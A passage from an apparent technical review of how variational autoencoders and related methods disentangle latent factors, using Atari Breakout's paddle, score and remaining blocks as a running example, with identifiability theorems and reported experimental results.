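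cⱼ = √(λⱼ − σ²) · uⱼ

up to order and sign, as long as the variances λⱼ are all different. If two variances are equal, the latents can mix those two directions freely, as in the Breakout example with columns of equal length.

The formula applies only to directions with λⱼ above σ². The decoder can treat smaller variations as pixel noise, and a latent for them would add more to the KL term than it removed from the reconstruction error. Such a latent collapses to the prior and carries no information about the input. For a β-VAE the threshold is βσ². *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (Wang and Ziyin, 2022) confirms this by solving for the best encoder and decoder directly, and shows that changing the variance of the prior does not move the threshold. *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE* (2023) studies the training process and finds that the collapsed solution becomes the only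 stable one once β passes a sharp threshold.

Deep networks follow the same broad pattern. Lucas and colleagues trained nonlinear VAEs with 200 latents on handwritten digits at several fixed values of σ². The share of collapsed latents fell from 90% at σ² = 10 to 27% at 1, 3% at 0.1 and none at 0.01. On photographs of faces, the share fell from 81% at σ² = 10 to 3% at 1, but then rose to 33% at 0.1.

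### An idealised wall of blocks

These results let us calculate when a linear β-VAE would give the number of remaining blocks its own latent. The following idealised model of the wall leaves out the paddle and the ball. Each frame has a number f, drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and each of the 108 blocks stands with probability f, independently of the others. Every count of standing blocks from 0 to 108 is then equally likely. A standing block is coded as 1 and a missing one as 0.

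Over many frames, each block stands half the time, so its variance is ½ · ½ = 1/4. Two blocks are independent given f, but both are more likely to stand when f is high, so their covariance equals the variance of f, 1/12.

A direction assigns a weight aᵢ to each block, with squares that add up to 1. The variance along it is

(1/4 − 1/12) + (1/12)(a₁ + … + a₁₀₈)² = 1/6 + (a₁ + … + a₁₀₈)²/12

The variance is largest when all the weights are equal, because their sum then reaches its maximum, √108. The first principal component is therefore the number of blocks divided by √108, and its variance is 1/6 + 9, or about 9.17. Along any direction at right angles to it, the weights add up to zero, so the variance is only 1/6.

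| Direction | How many | Variance of each | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All blocks together (the count) | 1 | 9.17 | 34% |
| Patterns with weights that add up to zero | 107 | 0.167 | 66% altogether |

A linear β-VAE with βσ² = 1 keeps the count, because 9.17 is above the threshold of 1, and drops the other 107 directions, so all its other latents are empty. The same happens whenever βσ² is between 0.167 and 9.17. Above this range, the latent for the count collapses too.

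Below the range, all 108 directions are worth encoding. A model with 30 latents would use one for the count and 29 for other patterns. Those patterns all have the same variance, so the noise doesn't favour any particular choice among them, and nothing would lead a latent to represent one specific block.

At βσ² = 1, the noise in the latent for the count has a variance of 1/9.17, or a standard deviation of 0.33. The latent's mean is an exact linear function of the count and changes by 0.03 per block, so the noise is equivalent to about 11 blocks. The decoder has no information about which blocks are missing, so it draws a full wall as 108 blocks at 95% of full brightness and a half-empty wall as 108 blocks at 50%, wherever the gaps are. In a traversal, the whole wall would fade in and out evenly.

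These thresholds depend on how the image represents a block. If a block covered 20 pixels instead of one, all the variances and the range for βσ² would be 20 times as large.

In real play, the blocks are not interchangeable, as was assumed above. The ball reaches the lowest rows first, so blocks in the upper rows are present in more frames and may vary much less. The first component would then give the blocks unequal weights, and its latent would track a weighted count. A row present in every frame would have zero weight. The rows' colours also matter, because a block that contrasts more with the background changes the pixel values more. The other patterns would also have different variances, and some, such as the difference between the left and right sides of the wall, could exceed the threshold and be encoded in separate latents.

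PCA uses the variance over the whole dataset, but according to *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, nonlinear VAEs align their latents with local variance, meaning the main differences between similar images. The researchers slightly altered every image in dSprites and another standard dataset. The factors stayed the same, but the main local differences no longer lined up with them. Disentanglement then dropped drastically in the leading VAE-based methods, while a method that relies on the order of images in time did as well as before. A VAE may therefore isolate the number of blocks on one set of Breakout frames and fail on another that looks almost the same.

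### Identifying factors by their orthogonal effects

Allen's proof that the factors can be recovered requires them to be independent, which they are not in recorded play. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, prove a similar result for dependent factors, also without labels. They require the process that turns factors into images to be invertible and extremely smooth, and make three further assumptions:

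- **Orthogonal effects:** at every point, small changes in different factors change the image in orthogonal ways.
- **No purely joint variation:** suppose two models of the same images both have orthogonal effects, and compare the directions of these effects. If changing any one factor alone never turns one set of directions relative to the other, then changing several factors together does not either.
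- **All combinations available:** each factor has a limited range, and every combination of values within these ranges can occur, even if some are rare.

Under these assumptions, any two models that produce the same distribution of images have the same factors, up to their order and a separate rescaling of each. If the factors are independent, the third assumption can be replaced by the weaker requirement that at most one factor is Gaussian and a condition on how the process behaves at the extremes of each factor's range.

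The proof compares the codes of two such models. In both, the latents have orthogonal effects, so at each point converting one code into the other amounts to rescaling the latents, rotating them and rescaling them again. The proof must then show that this rotation only reorders the axes or flips their signs.

With two factors such as b and p, the available combinations fill a square after rescaling. Its sides are the frames with a full wall, an empty wall, the paddle at the far left and the paddle at the far right. The conversion must map sides to sides and corners to corners, so along each side the rotation can only swap or flip the axes. The rotation is therefore constant along the two sides that meet at a corner. The second assumption then makes all the rotation's derivatives zero at that corner, and the smoothness of the process extends this constant rotation to the whole square.

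This result does not contradict the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues, although Simon and colleagues present the result as a challenge to the view that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. The theorem's mixed factors still produce the same images, but the new result excludes them because they violate at least one of the new assumptions.

How much this helps depends on whether the quantities people name satisfy the assumptions. Simon and colleagues make orthogonal effects part of the definition of a factor rather than a property to check in a dataset, so a quantity that matters to a person may not count as a factor. The second assumption is particularly hard to assess because it concerns pairs of models, but the proof would not extend beyond the edges of the square without it. The third assumption fails when one quantity limits another, as the number of blocks limits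 the score in Breakout.

To test the result, the researchers trained 720 normalising flows, which are invertible networks that compute exact probability densities. The data were lists of numbers generated from three, six or nine factors whose effects were orthogonal. In half of the settings the factors were dependent, but every combination of them was still possible. Half of the flows were trained with a penalty that discouraged non-orthogonal columns in the Jacobian.

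The flows fitted the data about equally well with and without the penalty, but only the penalized flows generally recovered the factors. They recovered dependent factors about as well as independent ones. For six independent factors, Simon and colleagues also compared the flows with two kinds of VAE. The table gives the average correlation between each factor and its matching latent, and the mutual information gap (MIG), which compares how much information the best and second-best latents contain about each factor.

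| Model | Average correlation | MIG |
|---|---|---|
| Flow without the penalty | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| Flow with the penalty | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| VAE | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.89 | 0.33 |

A correlation of 0.71 can occur even when the factors are mixed, since u has the same correlation with b when the code (b, p) is rotated by 45 degrees. The low MIG shows more clearly that the flows without the penalty mixed the factors.

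Recovery was worse with nine factors. Training sometimes ended with a code that had folded over on itself, which breaks the third assumption. To reduce this, the researchers added another penalty that uses some prior knowledge of the factors' range. The orthogonality penalty also requires the full Jacobian at every training step, which they consider too much computation for images.

For images, they therefore removed the pressure towards orthogonality from a β-VAE instead, by replacing the encoder's separate Gaussian noise for each latent with a more flexible distribution and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Over ten seeds, the average MIG fell from 0.11 to 0.04 on dSprites, and from 0.23 to 0.06 on 3DShapes, a dataset of coloured objects in simple rooms. The flexible encoder could match the prior more closely, so if independence between the latents were enough for disentanglement,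 the scores should have risen.

Simon and colleagues explain this drop by citing a 2022 proof by Reizinger and colleagues that separate noise leads to orthogonal effects. Allen lists several errors in that proof, including a misapplied inequality, but both Allen and Rolínek and colleagues derive the same link in other ways. Even with separate noise, some β-VAE runs separated the factors far better than others. On 3DShapes, their MIG averaged 0.23 across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.18.

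## Using time, actions and side information to fix the axes

The methods so far treat frames as separate pictures. A recording of Breakout also contains the order of the frames, the buttons the player pressed, and often a score or timestamp for each frame. This information can rule out some of the codes that reconstruct every frame equally well. For example, when the paddle moves and the wall stays the same, only one latent changes in the code (b, p), but both latents change in the rotated code (u, v).

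### Letting only a few latents change between frames

Whitney, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Visual Concepts with Continuation Learning*, built an autoencoder that takes two consecutive frames and reconstructs the second:

1. The encoder produces a code for each frame.
2. A small network called a gating head compares the two codes and selects one latent.
3. The program takes the first frame's code and replaces the selected latent with its value from the second.
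4. The decoder draws the second frame from this combined code.

Any new information in the second frame must pass through the selected latents, so training favours codes that represent the usual changes with few latents. The Breakout model had three gating heads, so it could update up to three latents per frame.

Gradient-based training cannot adjust an all-or-nothing choice of a single latent in small steps, so the gating head starts by giving every latent a weight. The program adds noise to the weights, raises them to a power γ that grows during training, and rescales them. Without the noise, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31 at γ = 2, and 0.98 and 0.02 at γ = 10. By the end of training, each head selects one latent.

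The Breakout frames came from games played by a deep Q-network (DQN), a program that learns to play from the screen. In the trained model, changing one latent moved the paddle, and changing another altered the number of lives displayed. Whitney and colleagues show this only with latent traversals, which do not test the encoder, and they report no numerical score. They do not show a latent that controls the number of blocks.

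The gates explain the latent for lives better than the one for the paddle. The ball's two coordinates and the paddle's position often all change between frames, and three latents can encode these changes in any mixture. The number of lives rarely changes, so it has to be stored outside the latents that change all the time. The gates don't favor a separate latent for the number of blocks in the same way. When a block disappears, the code has to record which one so that the decoder draws the gap in the right place. A latent for the count would use one of the three updates without adding this information.

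*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) proves that pairs of images can be enough to identify the factors. In its model, the two images in a pair share the values of some factors, and the second image has newly drawn values for the other k. The learner knows k, but not which factors changed. The proof assumes that the factors are independent and continuous, and that the process that makes the images is smooth and invertible. Under these assumptions, any model of this form that reproduces the distribution of pairs has one latent per factor, though the latents may be in a different order and each may be rescaled separately.

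The proof also requires that, for every factor, two random pairs sometimes have only that factor unchanged in both. For example, if the blocks and the paddle stay the same in one pair, and the blocks and the ball stay the same in another, only the blocks are unchanged in both. If the paddle and the ball always changed together, no such comparison could separate them.

For practical use, Locatello and colleagues modified the β-VAE. For each pair of images, the modified model finds the latents whose encoder distributions differ least between the two images and averages those distributions, so both images get the same values for those latents. They trained more than 15,000 models on five datasets and report that the method reliably learns disentangled codes without needing labels to choose among models. Breakout doesn't meet the theory's assumptions, because the number of factors that change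 varies between pairs of frames, and the block count, when it changes, usually falls by one instead of taking a new random value.

The size of the changes can also help. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) presents evidence that most factors in natural video barely change between frames while a few change a lot. It proves that a model with such sparse changes identifies the factors up to order and sign. If the paddle moves by 1 and the blocks stay the same, the absolute changes add up to 1 in the code (b, p) but to 1.41 in (u, v). The squared changes add up to 1 in both codes, so a penalty on squares would not distinguish them.

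Other methods that use time recover variables only as directions in latent space. LeJEPA, which has no decoder, learns to predict one observation's code from another's. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) shows that, under its assumptions, LeJEPA recovers a system's state up to a linear transformation. Each latent can therefore still mix several factors, and *DSReg* (2026) proposes a method to separate them. Recovery also depends on the data. On a simulated robot arm, LeJEPA recovered the state when the samples covered all directions evenly, but not when the arm moved toward goals and its states were concentrated in a small region. Frames from a skilled Breakout player may cover a similarly narrow range of states.

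### Rewarding latents that an agent can control

Thomas, Pondard and colleagues (2017), in *Independently Controllable Factors*, used actions instead. They paired each latent f_k with a policy π_k, a rule that assigns probabilities to the available actions. Training rewards each policy for changing its own latent while leaving the others alone. The reward is the latent's selectivity:

sel(s, a, k) = E[ |f_k(s′) − f_k(s)| / Σⱼ |fⱼ(s′) − fⱼ(s)| ]

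Here s is the frame before action a and s′ is the frame after it, so selectivity is the latent's share of the total change in the code. Training minimises

E[½‖s − g(f(s))‖²] − λ · Σ_k E[Σ_a π_k(a|s) · sel(s, a, k)]

where f is the encoder, g is the decoder and λ sets the weight of the reward.

Suppose an agent can move a square horizontally and vertically. If each coordinate has its own latent, one policy can move the square horizontally and the other can move it vertically. Each latent then has a selectivity of 1, for a total of 2. If we rotate the code by 45 degrees, every such move changes both latents equally, so each has a selectivity of ½ and the total is 1.

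One test of this method used a small square on a grid of 12 by 12 pixels, with four moves and four latents. The numerator included only increases, so opposite moves could have separate latents. Two latents tracked the horizontal position in opposite directions, and the other two tracked the vertical position. A plain autoencoder reconstructed the images properly but did not separate the coordinates. The method still worked when up to half of the actions failed or were random. In another test, it recovered the positions of two handwritten digits without a reconstruction loss.

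The team then used MazeBase, a set of simple two-dimensional games, in which the agent is a red circle. They replaced the numbered latents with vectors φ, each describing a change in the code. Thomas, Beaudoin and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world*, define selectivity for these vectors as

S(h, φ) = E[log( A(h′, h, φ) / E[A(h′, h, φ′)] )]

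where h and h′ are the codes before and after the policy acts, A measures how well a vector matches the change between them, and the inner average runs over other possible vectors φ′.

In a model with two latents, the changes formed four clusters, one for each direction of movement. A redundant second "up" action fell into the same cluster as the first, and a diagonal action did not form a significant cluster of its own. The agent's position could be read from the code, in which the horizontal and vertical directions were perpendicular.

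This is evidence for separate directions, but not for separate latents. In the maze experiment, A depends only on the distance between φ and the actual change, so rotating both leaves the reward the same. *Independently Controllable Factors* reports that the network places the changes at the corners of a hypercube. With two latents, this is a square with its corners on the diagonals, which suggests that each move changed both latents, as in (u, v).

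Thomas and colleagues also tried policies lasting three steps and could predict their results in the latent space. But they describe the training as unstable, and the model often learned fewer kinds of change than they wanted.

### Applying controllability to Breakout

Pressing a button in Breakout moves the paddle immediately, but no button removes a block. A policy could remove one by returning the ball, but this takes many frames, during which the paddle and ball also move. A reward for changing one latent without changing the others therefore encourages a latent for the paddle and not for the number of blocks. *Independently Controllable Factors* acknowledges that its method separates only factors that the agent controls directly.

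Selectivity does not guarantee a pure latent for the paddle either. If only the paddle moves, the two latents of (b, p) have selectivities of 0 and 1, and those of (u, v) have ½ each, so the total is 1 for both codes. On the grid, a second kind of move broke this tie, but Breakout has no action that changes only the number of blocks.

Comparing an action with doing nothing is another way to isolate the paddle. *From Pixels to Factors* (2025) explains the idea with a lamp that may flicker on its own but changes far more often when someone flips its switch. In Breakout, the ball keeps moving and a block it hits disappears whether or not the player presses a button at that moment, so the immediate difference between the two outcomes is the paddle's position. The method covers only controllable factors, so it would not isolate the block count.

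Sawada (2018), in *Disentangling Controllable and Uncontrollable Factors of Variation by Interacting with the World*, examined how selectivity affects the encoding of objects outside the agent's control. The scenes contained one object the agent could move and others that moved at random. A plain autoencoder reconstructed all of them, but a model trained with selectivity reconstructed only the controllable object. Encoding a randomly moving object adds to the total change in the latents and so lowers the selectivity of the controlled ones. In Breakout, this penalty would affect the ball much more than the wall, which stays the same in most frames.

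Sawada added a second autoencoder for the uncontrollable objects and summed the two decoders' images. When both networks were trained from scratch, they sometimes failed to separate the two kinds of object, but training the first with selectivity beforehand fixed this. In two test scenes, each of the first network's latents had an absolute correlation of between 0.84 and 0.99 with one coordinate of the controllable object. A Breakout version would probably put the blocks in the second network, where the action-based reward could not separate their number from other variables.

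Actions can also help to separate factors that they affect only indirectly. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2021) models how each latent depends on the previous latents and the action, and favours models with few dependencies. Its example is a remote-controlled robot that can kick a ball near a tree, where the action directly affects only the robot and nothing moves the tree. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) explains that sparse dependencies encourage the mapping between true factors and learned latents to be sparse too, which limits how much the latents mix the factors.

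In Breakout, the action directly affects the paddle, and the ball removes blocks. Latents that mixed the paddle with the blocks would depend on both the action and the ball, so a penalty on dependencies would favour separating the paddle from the blocks. The penalty would not necessarily produce a latent for the number of blocks left. Whether the ball hits a block depends on which blocks remain, so the current count is not enough to predict the next count.

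### Side information that changes the factors' distribution

In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) proposed the identifiable VAE, or iVAE. Each image comes with an observed variable c, such as a label or time index, and the prior over the latents z becomes p(z|c). The latents must be independent given c, but their distributions can change with c.

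Suppose b and p are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1 early in the game, and the variance of b later rises to 4. The covariance of the rotated latents u and v is then (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are no longer independent in the later frames, which rules out the rotation. If only the mean of b changes, the covariance of u and v stays at (1 − 1)/2 = 0 and the rotation remains possible. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that changes in the means alone are not enough to fix the axes for Gaussian factors.

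Their main condition is that c changes the factors in enough different ways. Let n be the number of factors and k the number of parameters that describe how each one's distribution changes. The method needs at least nk + 1 values of c, and the resulting parameter changes must be linearly independent. For example, five normally distributed factors whose means and variances both change have k = 2, so they require 11 values. The function that turns factors into images must also be one-to-one. These conditions, along with some technical ones, identify the factors up to their order and a separate rescaling of each.

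The researchers tested the iVAE on simulated data with five factors and 40 time segments. The average correlation between each factor and its matching latent was above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE did not recover the factors well. The researchers also published a proof for discrete observations, but later found an error and withdrew that claim.

Elapsed time may not work as c for Breakout. The number of blocks falls during the game, but c has to change every factor's distribution, and the paddle may be spread across the screen in much the same way early and late. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that c can be any observed variable that changes the distributions suitably, such as a patient's identity. The player's identity might work similarly in Breakout, since players differ in where they keep the paddle and how many blocks they clear. However, competent players all keep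 the paddle near the ball, so the positions of the paddle and ball would still be correlated once c was known. The score is closely related to the number of blocks left, but using it as c comes close to giving the model that number.

### Factors defined by how they change the image

Other identifiability results use assumptions about how factors affect the pixels. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, allow the factors to be correlated, as they are in recorded play, provided that each can still vary on its own. They propose several criteria for separate factors:

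- **Disjoint effects (type D):** no pixel responds to more than one factor.
- **Overlapping effects (type M):** two factors can affect some of the same pixels, but neither affects all the pixels that the other does.
- **Sparsest description (type S):** the decoder Jacobian has fewer nonzero entries for the true factors than for any mixture of them.
- **Limited interaction (type H):** in the simplest case, the image is a sum of separate images, one for each factor.

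For each criterion, a theorem shows that a decoder recovers the true factors if it reproduces the images and meets the criterion, provided the true factors also meet it and cannot be split further. Types M and H need extra conditions. Disjoint effects are the strictest criterion, which fails when objects overlap or cast shadows. For factors with one dimension each, type S can fail only if the factors share more than half of the pixels they affect.

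The wall and the paddle affect different pixels, so type D would separate them, but it would also split the wall. If we treat each block's brightness as a continuous variable, the 108 blocks affect 108 separate patches of the screen and count as 108 factors. With enough latents, the criterion therefore leads to one latent per block. A latent for the total number of blocks would affect the whole wall and so overlap with these. The idealised linear β-VAE instead kept the total and discarded the individual blocks.

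Matthes and colleagues also tested a practical penalty on synthetic data. For each output value, the penalty multiplies how strongly one group of latents affects that value by how strongly another group does, and training minimises the sum of these products. An autoencoder with this penalty recovered two, three or five groups of factors when few outputs depended on more than one group. With more overlap, training more often ended in a poor solution.

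### Agreement between runs and agreement with the factors

Two autoencoders trained from different random seeds may learn the same latents even if those latents don't match anything a person would name. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes two properties. A model is statistically identifiable if repeated training gives the same representation, up to simple changes such as a rotation. It is structurally identifiable if the representation also matches the factors behind the data.

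Their first theorem concerns models whose training determines their outputs. If the decoder stretches or shrinks small distances by at most a factor of 1 + L, the codes from two runs agree up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most

ε = c · √(2L + L²) · Δ

where c and Δ are constants that do not depend on the model. Reducing L from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts this bound to about a third. When L is zero, the decoder preserves small distances exactly and only the rotation, reflection and shift remain.

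To remove the rotation, Nelson and colleagues apply linear ICA to the codes after training, so the model needs no retraining. This can work despite the nonlinear decoder because the theorem shows that the remaining ambiguity is approximately linear.

They tested this on pairs of existing models trained separately on the same data. For one pair of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of images, the average difference between the codes was 0.197 after matching only the order and signs of the latents. ICA reduced this to 0.145, and the best possible rotation, found by comparing the two codes directly, reduced it to 0.109. ICA therefore achieved 59% of the reduction possible with a rotation. For a pair of small language models, it achieved 25%.

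Matching the true factors also requires the factors to be independent and non-Gaussian, the image-generating process to roughly preserve distances, and the autoencoder to reconstruct the images perfectly. The researchers show that images of a square moving across a blank background preserve distances up to a constant scale, because equal small shifts change equal areas of the image. The same reasoning applies to the paddle while it stays fully on screen.

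They then compared plain autoencoders, with and without ICA, against specialised models on four image datasets. The table gives the average scores, where 1 is the best possible.

| Model | Modularity | Explicitness | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Plain autoencoder, then ICA | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.59 |

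With ICA, the plain autoencoder had the highest modularity, meaning its latents came closest to encoding one factor each. But both specialised models had higher compactness, so they came closer to encoding each factor in a single latent. Nelson and colleagues consider compactness less important, but it matters when looking for one latent that encodes the number of blocks. Their autoencoders had twice as many latents as factors, and they kept all the latents when applying ICA.

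The improvement also varied between datasets. Modularity rose from 0.34 to 0.79 on 3DShapes, but only from 0.42 to 0.44 on photographs of a real robot arm. QLAE, an autoencoder with discrete latents, reached 0.95 on 3DShapes. The researchers used the known factors to choose the training settings, so these scores show what the method can achieve when labels are available for tuning.

They also applied ICA to a large masked autoencoder trained on microscope images of cells. They then used decision trees, which split on one latent at a time, to detect whether a particular gene had been altered. For all six genes tested, ICA gave better results than rescaling the latents and removing their correlations. A random rotation after the same rescaling never did better than ICA, so the choice of axes affected how well the trees performed.

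The method is easy to try on an existing Breakout autoencoder, but its guarantee would not apply to ordinary recordings, because their factors are correlated. The guarantee also requires perfect reconstruction, which rules out a decoder that blurs the wall or omits the ball.

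## What latents encode in Breakout, and where the remaining blocks go

Researchers who trained autoencoders on Breakout found single latents for the paddle and the score, and the gated model of Whitney and colleagues also had one for the lives. The best evidence about the number of blocks left concerns the length of the whole code, which depends on all the latents.

### Single latents for the paddle and the score

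In a 2016 study that included Breakout, Higgins and colleagues trained a VAE with 30 latents on frames from a million-frame Atari collection, recorded while a trained DQN played. Varying one latent moved the paddle, and varying another changed the score.

It is unclear how strongly training held the code to the prior, because the main text gives β as 1.28 and the appendix gives it as 1. A value of 1 would make the model an ordinary VAE. Both values are low compared with the β of 5 used for two other Atari games, Seaquest and Frostbite. A comparable model with β = 0 did not separate the factors. This fits the earlier account of axis alignment, because at β = 0 the loss does not penalise the encoder for removing the noise that favours some axes over others.

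The traversals are selected examples. Higgins and colleagues showed traversals of the latents with the lowest variance, which carry the most information, and named a factor for only two of the 30 latents. They computed their numerical disentanglement score on images of simple shapes, where they controlled every factor, but not on Breakout.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests what a VAE does with linked quantities such as the score and the wall. The images showed an "amoeba" with four arms. One factor set the lengths of two arms and a second factor set the lengths of the other two, so a long third arm never appeared with a short fourth arm. A VAE with ten latents and β = 16.38 used one latent for each pair of arms rather than one for each arm, plus a third latent that selected which half of one factor's range was in use. The other seven latents were empty.

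The blocks left in the first wall determine the score, so if the amoeba result carries over, a single latent might represent both the score and the general state of the wall. The score latent is therefore the obvious place to look for the number of blocks, although Higgins and colleagues describe it only as changing the score. One could test this by watching the wall during the traversal, then plotting the latent's mean against known block counts. If the wall stayed full while the displayed score rose, the decoder would be drawing frames that cannot occur in the game.

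### Codes that drift as the game goes on

A latent can respond to the blocks without representing their number. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020), a program works out the aim of a game from examples of play ranked from worst to best. Its encoder compresses four consecutive greyscale frames into 64 latents. The researchers masked the score and the lives, and trained the code on five tasks at once:

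- restoring the frames, as in a VAE
- identifying the player's action between two successive moments
- predicting later codes from the current code and the actions taken
- estimating how many steps separate two moments in the same game
- picking which of two clips came from the better-ranked game

Brown and colleagues then plotted the latents while a recorded game of Breakout ran. Breaking a block often produced a small spike. Many of the latents seemed to invert as the game progressed, so Brown and colleagues describe them as a measure of elapsed time.

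A latent that encoded the block count would move to a new level each time a block broke and stay there. Neither pattern matches this. A spike returns to where it started. The slow drift is closer, but it appeared in many latents, and the researchers did not compare any of them with the number of blocks.

The training tasks help to explain the drift. To estimate the number of steps between two moments, the code must represent progress through the game. A single layer of weighted sums makes this estimate, so training favours a code in which progress lies along a straight line. The layer would work equally well with a rotated code, so there is no reason to expect a single latent to encode progress.

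There is also indirect evidence that some weighted sum of the latents rewards good play. Brown and colleagues froze the trained encoder and expressed the reward at each moment as a weighted sum of its 64 latents. A program that learned to play from this reward averaged about 390 points, although the best of the 12 example games had scored only 32. When they dropped the ranking task from the encoder's training, the average was still about 360. The weighted sum need not measure the remaining blocks, however, since a fixed reward for every step survived would also encourage a player to return the ball.

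In one test that illustrates this doubt, they evaluated a policy that never releases the ball, so the wall stays full for the whole game. Its total learned reward was 41.2, compared with 13.9 for a policy that averaged 41.2 points in the game. The idle policy's total was higher because its games lasted 7,000 steps, while the other policy's lasted about 1,000. Its reward per step was lower, at 0.006 against 0.014.

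The researchers then added two ranked games, an idle one at the bottom and a very good one at the top, and refitted the weights without changing the encoder. The idle policy's total fell to −5.0, so the code already contained a direction that separated idle games from real play. But an idle game has both a full wall and no moving ball, and either could explain the difference.

The example games also cover only part of the range of block counts. A game that scores 32 points has removed at most 32 blocks, so the encoder's inputs never included a wall with fewer than 76 blocks.

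### What other codes retain

Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a code of 25 latents without asking it to restore the picture. The code had to preserve the choices of an agent that could already play. Training minimises

E[KL(q(z|s) ‖ p(z)) + β · KL(π_E(·|s) ‖ π(·|z))]

where s is the frame, π_E gives the agent's probability for each action, and π gives the probabilities computed from the code z. The coefficient β here multiplies the match with the agent, so raising it weakens the compression, the reverse of its effect in a β-VAE.

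Abel then trained a separate network to reconstruct frames from the finished codes, at β = 2 and β = 2048. With the larger value, the reconstructed frames kept the position of the paddle and the shape of the blocks. So information about the blocks can survive even when it matters only for choosing actions, perhaps because the blocks affect where the ball goes next. The reconstruction network reads all 25 latents at once, so this experiment shows that the information is present but not which latent holds it.

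Takagi and colleagues write that their plot of remaining blocks uses PCA, but the caption describes the plane as formed by two latents, z₁ and z₂, so the plot might show individual latents. Even if the caption is right, they do not measure either latent against the number of blocks, and the count could change along a diagonal, depending on both latents.

More recent work with larger codes has had other aims. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) uses a single VAE with 512 latents for 26 Atari games, as the visual part of a network that models how games unfold. It evaluates the VAE by its squared error and by comparing original frames with their reconstructions. These checks suit that purpose, but both would give the same results if the code were rotated and the decoder undid the rotation, so they can't show whether individual latents correspond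 to meaningful variables.

### A code whose length follows the blocks

Two walls with the same number of blocks can look very different. A wall with only its left half and a wall with only its right half each have 54 blocks, yet they differ at all 108 places. Removing one block from either wall changes a single place. An encoder that gives similar codes to similar pictures will put a half-wall close to the same half-wall with one block missing, and far from the opposite half-wall.

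In one arrangement that fits this pattern, the full wall is encoded at the centre, and the code moves outwards as blocks disappear. Its distance from the centre then represents how many blocks are missing, and its direction represents which ones.

Nagano, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2019), in *A Wrapped Normal Distribution on Hyperbolic Space for Gradient-Based Learning*, built a VAE whose latent space is hyperbolic, meaning curved so that the space available grows exponentially with distance from any point. They reasoned that the possible histories of a game form a tree with the start at the root, and that the number of branches grows exponentially with the number of steps, too fast for flat space to keep them well separated. A circle of radius 5 has a circumference of about 31 on a flat plane and about 466 in the hyperbolic plane, where the circumference is 2π · sinh r.

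The tree records the order in which blocks were removed, but a frame shows only which blocks remain. Two games that remove the same two blocks in opposite orders produce the same wall. There are 108 possible walls with one block missing, 5,778 with two missing and 204,156 with three. The number peaks at 54 missing blocks and then falls to one for the empty wall, so the comparison with a tree fits the early part of a game better than the end.

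In their Breakout model, each code is a point with 21 coordinates that satisfy

−z₀² + z₁² + … + z₂₀² = −1, with z₀ > 0

The encoder produces 20 numbers, written h, and a fixed formula turns them into such a point:

μ = (cosh ‖h‖, sinh ‖h‖ · h/‖h‖)

The distance from the origin, (1, 0, …, 0), to this point is ‖h‖, the ordinary length of h. The program then adds noise in three steps:

1. It draws a noise vector from a normal distribution at the origin.
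2. It carries the vector across the surface to μ without changing its length.
3. It moves from μ along the surface, in the direction of the vector and for a distance equal to its length. The end point is the sampled code.

Nagano and colleagues call the result a pseudo-hyperbolic Gaussian. Its advantage over earlier proposals is an exact formula for the density. If the noise vector has length r, the log density of the code is the log density of the vector minus 19 · log(sinh r / r). The subtracted term corrects for the way the space spreads out. The model can therefore be trained much like an ordinary VAE, with a prior centred on the origin.

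They recorded 100,000 frames from a trained DQN that took a random action 10% of the time. They used 80,000 for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing, and reduced each frame to 80 by 80 greyscale pixels. Both the hyperbolic VAE and an ordinary one for comparison had 20 latents. The weight β rose from 0.1 to 4 over the first 30 passes through the data.

They first tested the decoder by picking random directions, increasing the length of the code from 1 to 10 along each, and decoding the results. In the hyperbolic VAE, the number of blocks fell gradually and consistently as the length increased. They measured this by the share of pixels in the wall region above a brightness threshold. The ordinary VAE was much less consistent, and its images still contained many blocks at a length of 200.

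These pictures need some caution because much of the sweep from 1 to 10 covers codes that are very unlikely under the prior. About 95% of vectors drawn from a standard normal distribution in 20 dimensions have lengths between 3.1 and 5.9. The threshold could also mislead if the rows differ in brightness once the picture is grey, because a wall that merely dimmed could then drop below it one row at a time.

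A second test, which used the encoder, avoids both problems. On the test frames, the length of the code had a correlation of 0.846 with the reward collected so far, compared with 0.712 for the ordinary VAE. A linear prediction from the length would therefore explain about 72% of the variance in reward, compared with 51% for the ordinary VAE. Neither model received the reward during training.

No single latent needs to share in this correlation. The length is

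‖h‖ = √(h₁² + h₂² + … + h₂₀²)

and a latent can be large and positive in one late frame and large and negative in another. Suppose that h and −h are equally common. The average of h₁ · ‖h‖ is then zero, and so is the average of h₁, which makes the correlation between h₁ and the length exactly zero. The same holds for any weighted sum of the latents. In that case the block count could be fully decodable from the code while lying along no straight direction. Nagano and colleagues do not report how individual latents behaved, so some may have followed the reward as well.

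The extra coordinate z₀ is a partial exception. It equals cosh ‖h‖, so it depends only on the distance from the origin and would track the number of blocks left as closely as that distance does. But it is computed from the 20 numbers the encoder produces, and the length of an ordinary code provides a similar number.

### A repeat with weaker correlations

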